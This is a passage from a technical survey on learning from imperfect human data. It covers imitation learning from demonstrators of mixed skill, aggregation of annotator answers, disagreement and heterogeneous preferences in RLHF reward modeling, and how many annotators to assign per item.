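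The tests used ten simulated demonstrators on four movement tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VILD scored 4,559, compared with 1,244 for the best existing method. Without the extra training on skilled demonstrators, VILD scored 1,848. But on a humanoid with the same type of noise, this extra training lowered the score from 4,840 to 3,781, below the best existing method's 4,274. VILD ranked the demonstrators correctly, but its noise estimates were less accurate for the worst ones.

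A robot can also infer skill and reward from one person's behavior. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020), a simulated person steers a robot across a map with roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The robot considers many combinations of preferences and skill. For each combination, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is the long-run value of the action under those preferences and *T* is the inverse of the rationality parameter, so a high *T* means low skill. A person who goes around an area from every starting point probably wants to avoid it, while one who sometimes crosses it and sometimes makes a pointless detour is more likely to be steering badly.

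In the simulations, the policy's regret (its shortfall in value) was about 100 times larger when the skill level was deliberately taken from the wrong group than when skill and preferences were inferred together. But the true combination of skill and preferences was always among the candidates in this comparison. When it was not, the joint method's regret rose about sixfold.

These methods work poorly when people make consistent mistakes. As *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes, the usual rationality assumption leads to the right policy only if people take the best action more often than any other. For example, a driver who always brakes too late will seem to prefer braking late.

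*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) infers rewards from several demonstrators without modeling their mistakes. For each demonstrator, it finds every reward under which that person's behavior falls short of the best possible by at most a given amount, then keeps only the rewards that qualify for everyone. The organizer has to supply that amount, and if it is too small for even one person, the method may discard the true reward.

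### LEOS-IL: learning from who did what

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow for consistent mistakes. In their method, LEOS-IL, a demonstrator's skill is the share of their recorded situation-action pairs that come from the best policy. The rest come from a worse policy, which may have systematic faults but is the same for all demonstrators.

The offline stage trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced each pair. Suppose two people with skills of 0.9 and 0.1 supplied equally many pairs. A good pair then came from the first person with probability 0.9, and a bad pair with probability 0.1. If the network assigns each person a probability of 0.5, the pair is equally likely to be good or bad. A formula based on this reasoning converts the network's predictions into a score, the probability that the pair is good.

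The formula requires each person's skill, which is unknown, so LEOS-IL starts with random values between 0.1 and 0.9. It trains the network using these values, then sets each person's skill to the share of their pairs that score above 0.5, and repeats both steps. This resembles EM, except that each pair counts as entirely good or entirely bad. If the skills end up nearly equal, the method restarts with new random values. It therefore cannot handle demonstrators who are equally skilled.

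The labels for good and bad can also end up reversed, as can rankings from comparisons. To prevent this, an expert checks the labels of five pairs, and the method flips all the labels if most of the five are wrong. Checking one pair worked nearly as well. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, checking one pair instead of five lowered the reward from 6,085 to 5,434 in one test and from 5,932 to 5,810 in another.

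In the online stage, the policy trains in a simulator and receives −log(1 − score) as its reward for each action. The scoring network has been trained only on the demonstrators' behavior, so its training continues with the policy's behavior added as bad examples. After each round, the method relabels a fixed share of the demonstrated pairs, those with the highest scores, as good. Relabeling stops once this set stops changing much, because a skilled policy behaves like the good demonstrations and the network would have trouble distinguishing the two.

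Pan and colleagues tested the method on four movement tasks, with six simulated demonstrators who each supplied 5,000 pairs. The demonstrators' skills were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other. The good pairs came from a fully trained policy and the bad ones from an early version of it. The last column of the table shows results for GAIL when it received only the good pairs. GAIL rewards a policy for behavior that a network cannot distinguish from the demonstrations.

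| Task | Skills | Behavior cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 to 0.9 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 0.1 to 0.9 | 21 | 17 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 0.1 to 0.9 | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 to 0.15 | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
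| Swimmer | 0.05 to 0.15 | 28 | 34 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 to 0.15 | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL beat every method that did not know which pairs were good, including three that are not in the table. When the demonstrators' skills varied widely, it did about as well as GAIL trained on only the good pairs. The comparison puts ILEED at a disadvantage, because ILEED cannot practice and the table averages its last five saved policies, even though it got worse as training went on. Its best saved policy on Swimmer in the first test scored 345, above LEOS-IL's 305, but picking that policy required the true reward.

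The offline stage estimated widely spread skills to within 0.004 on average. When all the skills were low, it overestimated them, and only 52% of the pairs it labeled good on Ant were good. The online stage raised this to 98%. Without relabeling, the reward on Ant fell from 5,932 to 3,316. Without the rule for when to stop relabeling, the reward fell to 1,018.

The simulated demonstrators differed only in how many good pairs they supplied, so only their skill could distinguish them. Real people also differ in their habits, and a network that recognizes someone by how they grip an object could wrongly treat that habit as a sign of high or low skill.

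Pan and colleagues also set the share of pairs to relabel as good to the true share, which an organizer would not know. On Ant with low skills, doubling this share from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the reward to 1,757, while halving it made almost no difference, so guessing low is safer.

### Selecting robot demonstrations

An organizer can also discard weak demonstrations and train in the usual way. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes CUPID, which chooses the demonstrations that most improve the trained policy's success. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) implemented CUPID in *CuraEval* by training a policy on all the data and letting it attempt the task 100 times. For each demonstration, they estimated its contribution to the policy's actions in successful attempts and subtracted its contribution to those in failed attempts. They averaged the rankings from three separately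 trained policies, which took 36 hours of GPU time.

Xu and colleagues tested CUPID and simpler selection methods on the same nut-and-rod task as ILEED, using 300 successful demonstrations. A policy trained on all of them succeeded 79.7% of the time. Training on only half the demonstrations gave success rates of 70.7% for a random half, 77.2% for the half CUPID selected and 76.5% for the shortest half. CUPID did better than the full set only when it kept three quarters of the demonstrations, at 82.0%. No selection method beat the full set by a statistically significant margin.

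Selecting demonstrations can also make the learned policy worse. One method that favored varied demonstrations kept 75, of which 51 came from the less skilled people and two from the most skilled. The resulting policy succeeded 41.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a policy trained on 75 demonstrations chosen at random.

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) shows how a demonstration's appearance can mislead. In a simulated task, 40% of the demonstrations dropped an object on the way to its goal. These faulty demonstrations scored higher for smoothness than the clean ones about three quarters of the time. Training on all the data gave a success rate of 36.0%, while training on only the clean data gave 62.7%. Curating the data with the best of seven scores, which compared each demonstration with the most similar others, gave 48.0%. Bedi chose faults that would be hard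 to detect from the movements alone, so the test shows that such scores can fail but doesn't measure how often they do.

### Written answers and other complex responses

Written demonstrations for language models avoid one of these problems because several people can answer the same prompt. But training on their answers is still behavior cloning, with the next word as the action, so the model again learns from good and bad writers alike. Counting votes doesn't help, because two people almost never write exactly the same answer.

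Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, replace exact matches with distances. The organizer chooses a measure of how different two answers are, and the method works only with those numbers. In one example, three people translated a sentence from Urdu. Two wrote similar, fluent sentences and the third wrote a garbled one. Using a distance based on shared sequences of words, the results were:

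| Translations | Distance |
|---|---|
| First and second | 0.433 |
| First and third | 0.859 |
| Second and third | 0.876 |

The simplest rule, the equivalent of a majority vote, picks the answer with the smallest average distance to the others. The averages are 0.646, 0.655 and 0.867, so it picks the first translation by a narrow margin. A second rule averages each annotator's distances over the whole dataset and always picks the answer from the annotator with the lowest average, regardless of what that person wrote for this item.

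Multidimensional annotation scaling (MAS) combines the two. It represents each answer as a point in space so that the distances between points match the measured ones as closely as possible. The center represents the unknown best answer. The model places annotator *u*'s answer to item *i* around the center with a spread that depends on γᵤδᵢ, where γᵤ is the annotator's usual error and δᵢ is the item's difficulty. This pulls clusters of similar answers and answers from reliable annotators toward the center, and MAS selects the answer closest to it.

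MAS assumes there is a single best answer. This is reasonable for many translations but not for a request to write a poem. Braylan and colleagues advise against combining answers when many different ones are equally valid. An organizer could still use the distances to find answers far from all the others and have someone read them.

### When an unusual style looks like low skill

Most of these methods treat agreement with other people as a sign of skill, so they can give a low score to a good demonstrator who does the task differently. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues warn that methods based on a single expert way of doing a task can label people who use other strategies as novices.

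Suppose three drivers repeatedly pass an obstacle that is equally safe to pass on either side. Two always go left and the third always goes right. If ILEED treats all three as skilled, its shared policy has to go left two thirds of the time, and the probability of observing one choice from each driver is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.15. If it treats the third driver as choosing at random, the shared policy can always go left, and the probability is 1 × 1 × 1/2, or 0.5. The second explanation fits better, so the third driver gets a skill of zero, even though someone choosing at random would not go right every time.

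Random choice becomes a worse explanation as the number of possible actions grows, so in this example ILEED would keep both styles if there were at least seven actions. VILD could instead attribute the third driver's choices to high noise. A distance-based method would place an unusual but excellent answer far from the center.

Favoring unusual demonstrations doesn't solve the problem, as the 41.7% success rate showed. The organizer needs evidence other than resemblance, such as whether the car arrived safely and how long it took. Before removing a low-scoring demonstrator, the organizer should watch a few of their recordings. If the demonstrator succeeds as often as the others and takes the same route each time, the low score probably reflects style rather than skill.

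A policy can also learn each style separately instead of averaging them. Tangkaratt and colleagues tested one such method, InfoGAIL, on their simulated demonstrators. It could perform well when they chose the right style, but it did poorly on average when it picked a style at random, because it had learned some of its styles from unskilled demonstrators.

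## Telling mistakes from real differences of opinion

An annotator with an unusual opinion can look unreliable. Suppose annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers, one short and one long, and 30% of all choices go to the long answer. This could happen because everyone prefers short answers but makes a mistake on 30% of choices, because 30% of the people prefer long answers, or because everyone prefers short answers but 30% of the people have mixed up the buttons.

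If each person judges one pair, these three crowds produce the same table. The organizer can recognize the first crowd if each person judges many pairs, because everyone in it chooses the long answer about 30% of the time. The other two still look identical, since in both, 30% of the people always choose the long answer.

A reliability model like that of Shejole and colleagues treats people who prefer long answers as adversarial when the majority prefers short ones, so it counts each of their votes for a long answer as a vote for a short one. If some people want long answers only to medical questions, and half the questions are medical, they agree with the majority half the time, so their votes get zero weight. A language model trained on reliability-weighted preferences would then learn to write short answers for everyone.

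### Evidence that separates the explanations

The organizer needs evidence from outside the table. In the three invented crowds, it would look like this:

| Evidence | Everyone slips | Some prefer long answers | Some mixed up the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random people agree | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| A person repeats their own earlier choice | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Two people who usually choose "long" agree | no such people | 100% | 100% |
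| Score on checkable questions | 70% for everyone | 100% for everyone | 0% for those who mixed up the buttons |
| Reason for choosing "long" | "I misclicked" | "I wanted the detail" | "I wanted the short one" |

Asking a person the same question twice identifies random slips. Nguyen, Halpern and colleagues note in *Probabilistic Modeling for Crowdsourcing Partially-Subjective Ratings* that survey designers often rely on this check when opinions may differ, since people can pass it with unusual answers if they give them consistently. But a person can repeat a mistake, and a group can share one. Agreement within a group is therefore stronger evidence of a real difference of opinion when its members also do well on questions with checkable answers.

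Annotators' stated reasons show when they have interpreted the question differently, a problem the other checks miss. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three can be careful and consistent while answering different questions. The remedy is a clearer instruction, because reliability weights and separate models would leave the question ambiguous.

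### Inferring one answer

Some questions do have one answer, and the methods of the earlier sections suit them. Contested questions can also call for a single answer, for practical reasons. A website must either remove a comment or leave it up, however the annotators are split. Sometimes the system doesn't know whom it is serving, and sometimes accuracy or safety matters more than individual taste.

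In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that a majority vote settles social disputes without anyone deciding whose view should count. They cite a study of misinformation in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web pages. In the dataset of possibly offensive comments they used, annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic at all.

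The usual way to combine annotators' preferences is to fit a single reward model to all their choices. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that this cannot work exactly, because a mixture of annotators with different rewards generally does not follow the Bradley-Terry model, even if each annotator does.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing Z over X equal those of choosing Z over Y plus those of choosing Y over X. In the paper's example, one person gives X, Y and Z rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 1, 2 and 4. On average, they choose Y over X 73.1% of the time and Z over Y 80.6% of the time. A single annotator who fit the model and had those rates would choose Z over X 91.9% of the time. The pair does so 91.7% of the time, a tiny difference that more data will not remove.

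Differences in rationality alone have the same effect, and it can be larger. Suppose the rewards of X, Y and Z increase in steps of two, and half the choices come from an annotator with a rationality of 1 and half from a spammer. Y is then chosen over X 69% of the time, and Z over Y equally often. A single Bradley-Terry annotator with those rates would choose Z over X 83% of the time, but in the mixture the rate is only 74%.

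When people disagree, a single reward model must misstate some of their choices, and how it compromises between them depends on which pairs the organizer collected. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, the model ranks options by how often people prefer each one to an alternative drawn at random from the dataset. They estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 opinion-survey questions. For 306 of them, changing how often each alternative appeared could change the ranking, and for 136 it could change which option ranked first.

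A single reward model also fails to capture how strongly people feel. In another of their examples, nine people in ten slightly prefer answer B to answer A, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. The tenth finds B offensive and gives it −10, against 0.5 for A. B wins 56% of the comparisons, so the model ranks it first, although its average reward is −0.1 and A's is 0.5. B would win just as often if everybody preferred it by 0.24. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank answers by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

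Recording who gave each answer helps separate mistakes from real differences of opinion. If the organizer asks each person twice, 31% choose B both times when everyone agrees, and 35% do when one in ten is offended. Shirali and colleagues use such linked answers to correct the training of a language model. They also consider asking every type of person about every pair, but with more than three types, no loss that trains the language model directly, as DPO does, can use the split votes and still lead to the policy with the best average reward. They suggest training one reward model for each type and averaging the results.

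An annotator who chooses carefully looks the same in the data as one with strong preferences. If the organizer assumes that all annotators are equally rational, averaging gives the careful ones extra influence.

### Keeping the spread of answers

The organizer can also report how answers vary instead of choosing one. A company testing a product may care less about the average score than about whether some customers hate it. If some do, the company could sell two versions. Unlike uncertainty about a true label, this variation does not shrink as more people answer.

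Honest disagreement is hard to tell apart from carelessness. Nguyen and colleagues predict the mean and standard deviation of an item's honest ratings from its features, and assume that careless ratings cluster around the middle of the scale. The EM algorithm then estimates the probability that each rating is honest. An unusual rating therefore counts less against an annotator when honest ratings of that item are predicted to vary widely.

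Suppose that 80% of an annotator's ratings are honest and that the careless ratings have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The annotator rates an item 2 when honest ratings of it average 4. If honest ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability that this rating is honest is 0.4%. If their standard deviation is 1.5, the probability is 64%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 24,132 ratings of how smoothly apps ran on phones with different hardware. They replaced some of the workers with simulated careless ones, based on people they had asked to invent ratings without watching the videos, who mostly avoided 1 and 5. As they replaced more workers, separate regressions for the mean and the spread quickly became less accurate, while their model lost little accuracy.

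Gordon and colleagues object that a distribution of labels doesn't show who disagrees or why. If 40% of people find a comment toxic, it may matter whether the comment targets them.

### Modeling groups or individuals

Jury learning trains a network to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, using the text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups they belong to. The operator then chooses the makeup of the jury, such as six women and six men, and the program draws many juries with that makeup from the annotators. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of these averages as the verdict.

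Gordon and colleagues' method, jury learning, predicts each annotator's rating separately. They used 107,620 comments, each with five ratings from 0 to 4. On new comments, jury learning's predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everyone. Predictions based only on the annotators' groups were off by 0.81, so people in the same group still differed a great deal. Compared with the standard model, jury learning reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators.

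When moderators of online communities designed their own juries, the verdict changed on 14% of comments. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. Someone still has to choose the jury, though others can see what was chosen.

If a system serves one person at a time, it can use that person's preferences. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a network to summarize a few of a user's comparisons as a list of numbers, called a latent variable. The reward model takes this list as input along with the answer, so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another.

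With two simulated users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty, the method correctly predicted 74.75% of choices, against 49.84% for a single reward model. With four users, the figures were 61.49% and 53.48%. The test strongly favored personalization because the researchers had removed the pairs on which all the users agreed. The method assumes that the user's few example choices contain no mistakes, so a misclick could make its predictions much worse.

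*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a simpler approach, LoRe, which represents each person as a set of weights on a few shared reward functions. If there are two functions, one scoring detail and the other warmth, LoRe needs only two weights for a new person, which it can estimate from a handful of comparisons.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines four reward networks for simulated robots. A fifth network, the router, sets the weight of each one based on a clip of the robot's behavior. On six running and walking tasks with labels from 100 people, the resulting policies averaged 84.3 points, compared with 77.4 for the same design with one reward network. With labels from ten people, the difference was negligible.

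PrefMoE does not, however, represent opposing opinions about the same clip. The router has no information about who is judging, so each clip gets a single reward, and the limits that Shirali and colleagues proved still apply. Its gains come from a more flexible reward. *MiCRo* (2025) instead gives each hidden subgroup its own reward model and mixes their predicted choices, so it can represent annotators who disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers, so pairwise choices alone are not enough.

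### Preferences made up on the spot

Modeling people separately makes sense only if they have lasting opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many recorded preferences did not exist until somebody asked. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

Their data contain more inconsistencies than the greeting that one person rated three different ways. Another annotator gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. A third gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harmfulness rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where someone rated two requests with the same meaning, the ratings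 differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which a person had given identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to having no opinion, 14 to an opinion formed on the spot, four to errors in doing the task and one to a real but unsettled view. These shares can't show how common such answers are overall, because only inconsistent ratings were examined. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment of whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about.

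The best reply is that a good noise model can account for all this. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and it is reasonable to train on that preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reasoning for some opinions formed on the spot, but object that such a model cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to the wording.

For pairwise comparisons, the reply seems right about people with no opinion, whose random choices have the same effect as a spammer's. It fails when the wording or order biases many people in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves the trained model.

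### Choosing a treatment

These checks suggest an order of work:

1. Decide what the result is for. Liu and colleagues list an average, a subgroup's view, a personal view and a robust compromise as possible targets, and no statistical test can choose among them.
2. Make sure the data links answers to people and includes some repeated and some checkable questions. If it doesn't, ask some of the same people again about the items that divided them. If that is impossible, keep the vote shares and avoid reliability weights on matters of taste.
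3. Score the checkable questions. Use a reliability model, or remove people, where the errors are plain.
4. Compare how often people contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other, using the agreement statistics described later. If the rates are similar, there is little sign of lasting differences, so pool the answers and treat close results as ties. If answers change with the wording, rewrite the question or average over several wordings.
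5. Ask some of the consistent dissenters for their reasons. If they understood the question differently, clarify it and collect those answers again.
6. Treat what remains as real disagreement. Keep the distribution if users of the data need to see the range of opinion. Model groups if a decision must cover everyone and somebody can justify whose views count. Model individuals if the system can identify its user and has several answers from that person. If it must give everyone the same answer, state the rule that chooses it and report how many people disagreed.

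## Deciding how many people should answer each query

If 50 annotators each label the same 1,000 items, the organizer pays for 50,000 answers. With three answers per item, the organizer pays for 3,000. Researchers sometimes test methods on full tables, in which every annotator labels every item, as Chhan and colleagues did with their simulated crowds, but few organizers can afford to collect one.

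With 3,000 answers, the organizer still has to choose between many items with one answer each and fewer items with several. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time and err independently, and the majority vote decides:

| Answers per item | Items labeled | Share of labels that are right | Right labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 70.0% | 2,100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 78.4% | 784 |
| 5 | 600 | 83.7% | 502 |
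| 15 | 200 | 95.0% | 190 |

The best row depends on what the labels are for. A website that uses each label to decide whether to delete a comment needs the bottom rows, while someone training a classifier may do better with the top one.

Some of these answers are unnecessary, because a third person cannot change the majority if the first two agree. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, therefore stop asking once one side has enough votes to win. Two annotators with 70% accuracy disagree 42% of the time, so the average item needs 2.42 answers instead of three, and 3,000 answers cover about 1,240 items at the same accuracy. However, the organizer has to wait for the first answers before requesting the next.

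All these figures assume independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli) found that nine language models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent voters. Human annotators can also follow conflicting conventions. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated people marking objects in pictures. Agreement improved little beyond six to eight annotators, and two camps of similar size lowered it even when their total number rose.

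### Assigning items at random

*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) analyzes a simple design for questions with two possible answers. Each question goes to ℓ annotators, each annotator gets *r* questions, and the pairing is random. For example, 1,000 questions with ℓ = 3 and *r* = 60 require 50 annotators.

Under random assignment, each of the 50 people shares items with most of the others, so evidence about one person helps the organizer assess everyone else. If the same three people always worked on the same items, the organizer could compare each of them only with the other two.

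Like EM, the method for combining the answers alternates between scoring the items and weighting the annotators. But it weights an annotator's answer on each item based on their answers on the other items, so no answer counts as evidence for itself.

The number of answers needed depends on the quality of the crowd, which Karger and colleagues define as

*q* = the average of (2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is an annotator's accuracy. With enough items, and at least 1 + 1/*q* of them per annotator, the share of wrong labels is at most

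2 exp(−ℓ*q*/32).

The error therefore falls exponentially with redundancy, and halving *q* doubles the number of answers needed for the same guarantee.

Two crowds with the same average accuracy can have very different values of *q*. If everyone is right 70% of the time, *q* is 0.16. If 40% of the annotators are always right and the rest guess, the average accuracy is also 70%, but *q* is 0.4. Majority vote does equally well with both crowds. But an organizer who could recognize the guessers in the second crowd would make a mistake only when guessers gave all the answers to an item, and then only half the time. The error rate would be 10.8% with three answers per item and 3.9% with five, compared with 21.6% and 16.3% for majority vote.

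In the worst case, the number of answers that majority vote needs grows with 1/*q*² rather than 1/*q*. If one annotator in ten is always right and the others guess, *q* is 0.1, so 1/*q*² is 100 and 1/*q* is 10.

The bound shows how the number of answers needed grows, but it is too loose for setting a budget. For an error of 5% with *q* = 0.4, it gives 295 answers per item. The matching lower bound shows only that no method can guarantee this error for every crowd of that quality with fewer than about three answers.

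A second formula is more useful in practice. The method beats majority vote only if

(ℓ − 1)(*r* − 1)*q*² > 1.

With three answers per item, each annotator must label at least 21 items if *q* is 0.16, and at least five if *q* is 0.4. Karger and colleagues saw similar thresholds for other methods, including EM. In a test with 28 Mechanical Turk workers comparing colors, *q* was about 0.175. The formula predicted an advantage from about five answers per item, but the advantage appeared at about eight.

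The analysis assumes that all items are equally difficult, that annotators err independently and are better than chance on average, and that the organizer cannot find the same person again. Under that last assumption, Karger and colleagues prove that adjusting the assignments as answers arrive cannot improve the worst case by more than a constant factor. The next section covers choosing a particular person for each query, which requires annotators who come back.

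An organizer who doesn't know *q* can start by assuming that it is ½ and have two separate groups of annotators each label everything. If the two sets of labels nearly match, the organizer can stop. Otherwise the organizer halves the assumed *q* and repeats the process.

### More items or more answers for training

When the labels will train a classifier, a wrong label matters less, because the classifier learns from many items at once. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) compared getting more answers about the same items with getting answers about new ones. It used 12 datasets, flipped correct labels at random, and trained decision trees, which classify items through a series of questions. On a mushroom dataset, more answers about the same mushrooms improved the classifier faster when there were 100 mushrooms and annotators were right 60% of the time, but new mushrooms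 were better when there were 50 and annotators were right 80% of the time.

The best number of answers per item can depend on how much the item itself costs. If obtaining an item costs three times as much as one answer, an item with five answers costs only twice as much as an item with one. At this price and 60% accuracy, five answers per item beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

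Lin and colleagues looked for the conditions that favor repeated labels when items are free. They identified three:

- **The classifier is flexible.** Suppose a program must learn from people's ages who is over 65. If it can only choose a single cutoff, a few wrong labels hardly move the cutoff. A program that can draw any number of boundaries will fit the wrong labels too. In simulations with 500 answers, simple linear classifiers did best with one answer per item, while decision trees and other flexible classifiers did better with several.
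- **The annotators are moderately accurate.** Three votes raise 70% accuracy by 8.4 points, but they raise 55% by only 2.5 points and 95% by 4.3.
- **The budget is small.** With annotators at 75%, repeated labels trained better decision trees until the budget reached about 60,000 answers. With annotators at 55%, single labels took the lead at about 4,000.

These experiments used small, old-fashioned classifiers. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 experiment by Chen, Yu and Bowman in which collecting one label per example was better for fine-tuning language models at realistic error rates.

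The organizer can collect more answers for some items than for others. Sheng and colleagues collected three answers for each item and then bought more only where they seemed most useful. Choosing the items with the most evenly split votes failed. This method never returned to items whose first three answers agreed, even though all three can be wrong. It also kept buying answers for items with, say, 600 votes against 400, where the majority is almost certainly right.

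A better measure assumes at first that every rate of "yes" votes is equally likely, then uses the votes to compute the probability that the true rate lies on the other side of one half from the majority vote. This probability is 31% for two votes against one, 6% for three against none and practically zero for 600 against 400. Sheng and colleagues combined this measure with the classifier's uncertainty about the item. At 60% annotator accuracy, the trained classifiers averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when the extra answers were spread evenly.

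A project can hire better annotators instead of more of them. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, a 2024 study of fine-tuned language models, priced a good label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents. Buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above $1,024. The thresholds would differ for other tasks and prices, but the pattern makes sense because weak labels help most when the budget would otherwise buy very few labels.

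### When a shared model replaces overlap

With one answer per item, annotators cannot be compared directly with one another. Ordinary EM takes each answer as the majority vote, so it estimates every annotator's error rate as zero. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) instead compare each annotator with a classifier. Like Raykar and colleagues, they alternate between training the classifier and estimating the annotators' confusion matrices, but they count each annotator's errors against the classifier's predictions alone.

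This works because the classifier has learned from all the annotators. Suppose it is right 85% of the time on a two-class task and its errors are unrelated to the annotators'. An annotator with 90% accuracy will agree with it on 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of items, and one who guesses at random will agree on 50%. The classifier's predictions therefore serve as a second label for every query. A reward model's predictions serve the same purpose for comparisons that only one person has judged.

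Khetan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated annotators, of whom about a fifth were always right and the rest guessed. With the total number of answers fixed, their classifier did best with one answer per picture. But a classifier trained on labels from ordinary EM improved as the number of answers per picture rose from one to five, even though it had fewer pictures to learn from. The best number of answers per picture therefore depends on the method that will use them.

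They found the same advantage with real annotators when they used one label per photograph from MS-COCO, a set of photographs in which people had marked the objects. When they used all of the roughly nine labels per photograph, the choice of method mattered little. Their method had an F1 score of 0.451, compared with 0.447 for EM and 0.433 for majority vote.

For two classes and equally good annotators, Khetan and colleagues prove that one label per item is best if the annotators are at least 82.5% accurate and there is enough data. With 100 annotators and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 48,000 answers from each, though 500 were enough in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

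Some overlap between annotators is still needed. If only one person labels the pictures of gulls, the classifier learns that person's mistakes, and its predictions then make them look correct. Assigning pictures at random prevents this, but the classifier can still learn a mistake that most annotators share. An annotator with only ten answers is as hard to assess against a classifier as against other people. On a new task, the classifier may be too inaccurate to use for assessing anyone, or so flexible that it memorizes every answer and makes everyone look reliable. Overlap is also the most direct way to find out whether people disagree about the question itself.

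*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) gives a theoretical reason to label and train together. Some learning algorithms tolerate no wrong labels. If annotators are right 90% of the time, getting every label right with 95% probability takes 15 votes per item for 1,000 items and 29 for a million. The researchers instead train classifiers along the way and use them to decide where to ask for more answers, which keeps the average number of answers per item constant however large the dataset is. But their proof requires that a substantial share of annotators never err. If those annotators are a minority, an expert must also answer a few gold questions.

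### One label per item for comparing classifiers

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with a large enough budget, collecting one answer per test item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two classifiers on a two-class task. For this common purpose, then, a test set does not need cleaner labels than a training set, contrary to what one might expect. Dorner and Hardt also checked billions of combinations of settings by computer and found no exception at smaller budgets.

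Suppose that one classifier alone is right on 6% of items and the other alone on 3%, so the true gap is three points. Answers that are right 70% of the time shrink the measured gap to 0.03 × 0.4 = 1.2 points. Three votes per item shrink it less, to 1.7 points, but leave only a third as many items. With 3,000 answers, the better classifier wins with these probabilities:

| Design | Measured gap | Standard error | Better classifier wins |
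|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 items, one answer | 1.2 points | 0.55 points | 98.6% |
| 1,000 items, three answers | 1.7 points | 0.95 points | 96.4% |
| 600 items, five answers | 2.0 points | 1.22 points | 95.1% |

In general, collecting three answers per item instead of one multiplies the gap by at most 1.5, while using three times as many items makes the comparison 1.73 times as precise.

The result holds only if each item has a right answer that annotators give more often than the wrong one. As in tuning with noisy labels, the errors must also not favor the worse classifier. Finally, items must be cheap to obtain. By the same arithmetic, at 70% accuracy, three answers per item become a better choice than one once obtaining an item costs about as much as one answer.

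Single labels also give the wrong absolute score. A classifier that is right 90% of the time agrees with these answers on only 66% of items. Dorner and Hardt therefore make an exception when the organizer needs the accuracy itself. They also recommend first collecting several answers on a small sample to check the instructions.

Newer studies appear to contradict them. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 answers per item can make comparisons between models more reproducible. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) also favored collecting more answers per item, usually more than ten, over including more items.

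These studies instead treat disagreement as part of what a model should reproduce, so an item that 60% of people call toxic differs from one that 90% call toxic. Their simulated models also give several answers to each item, so extra answers reduce the noise from the models as well as from the crowd.

A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the choice of score matters. For each score, the table gives the smallest budget at which a simulated comparison reached statistical significance.

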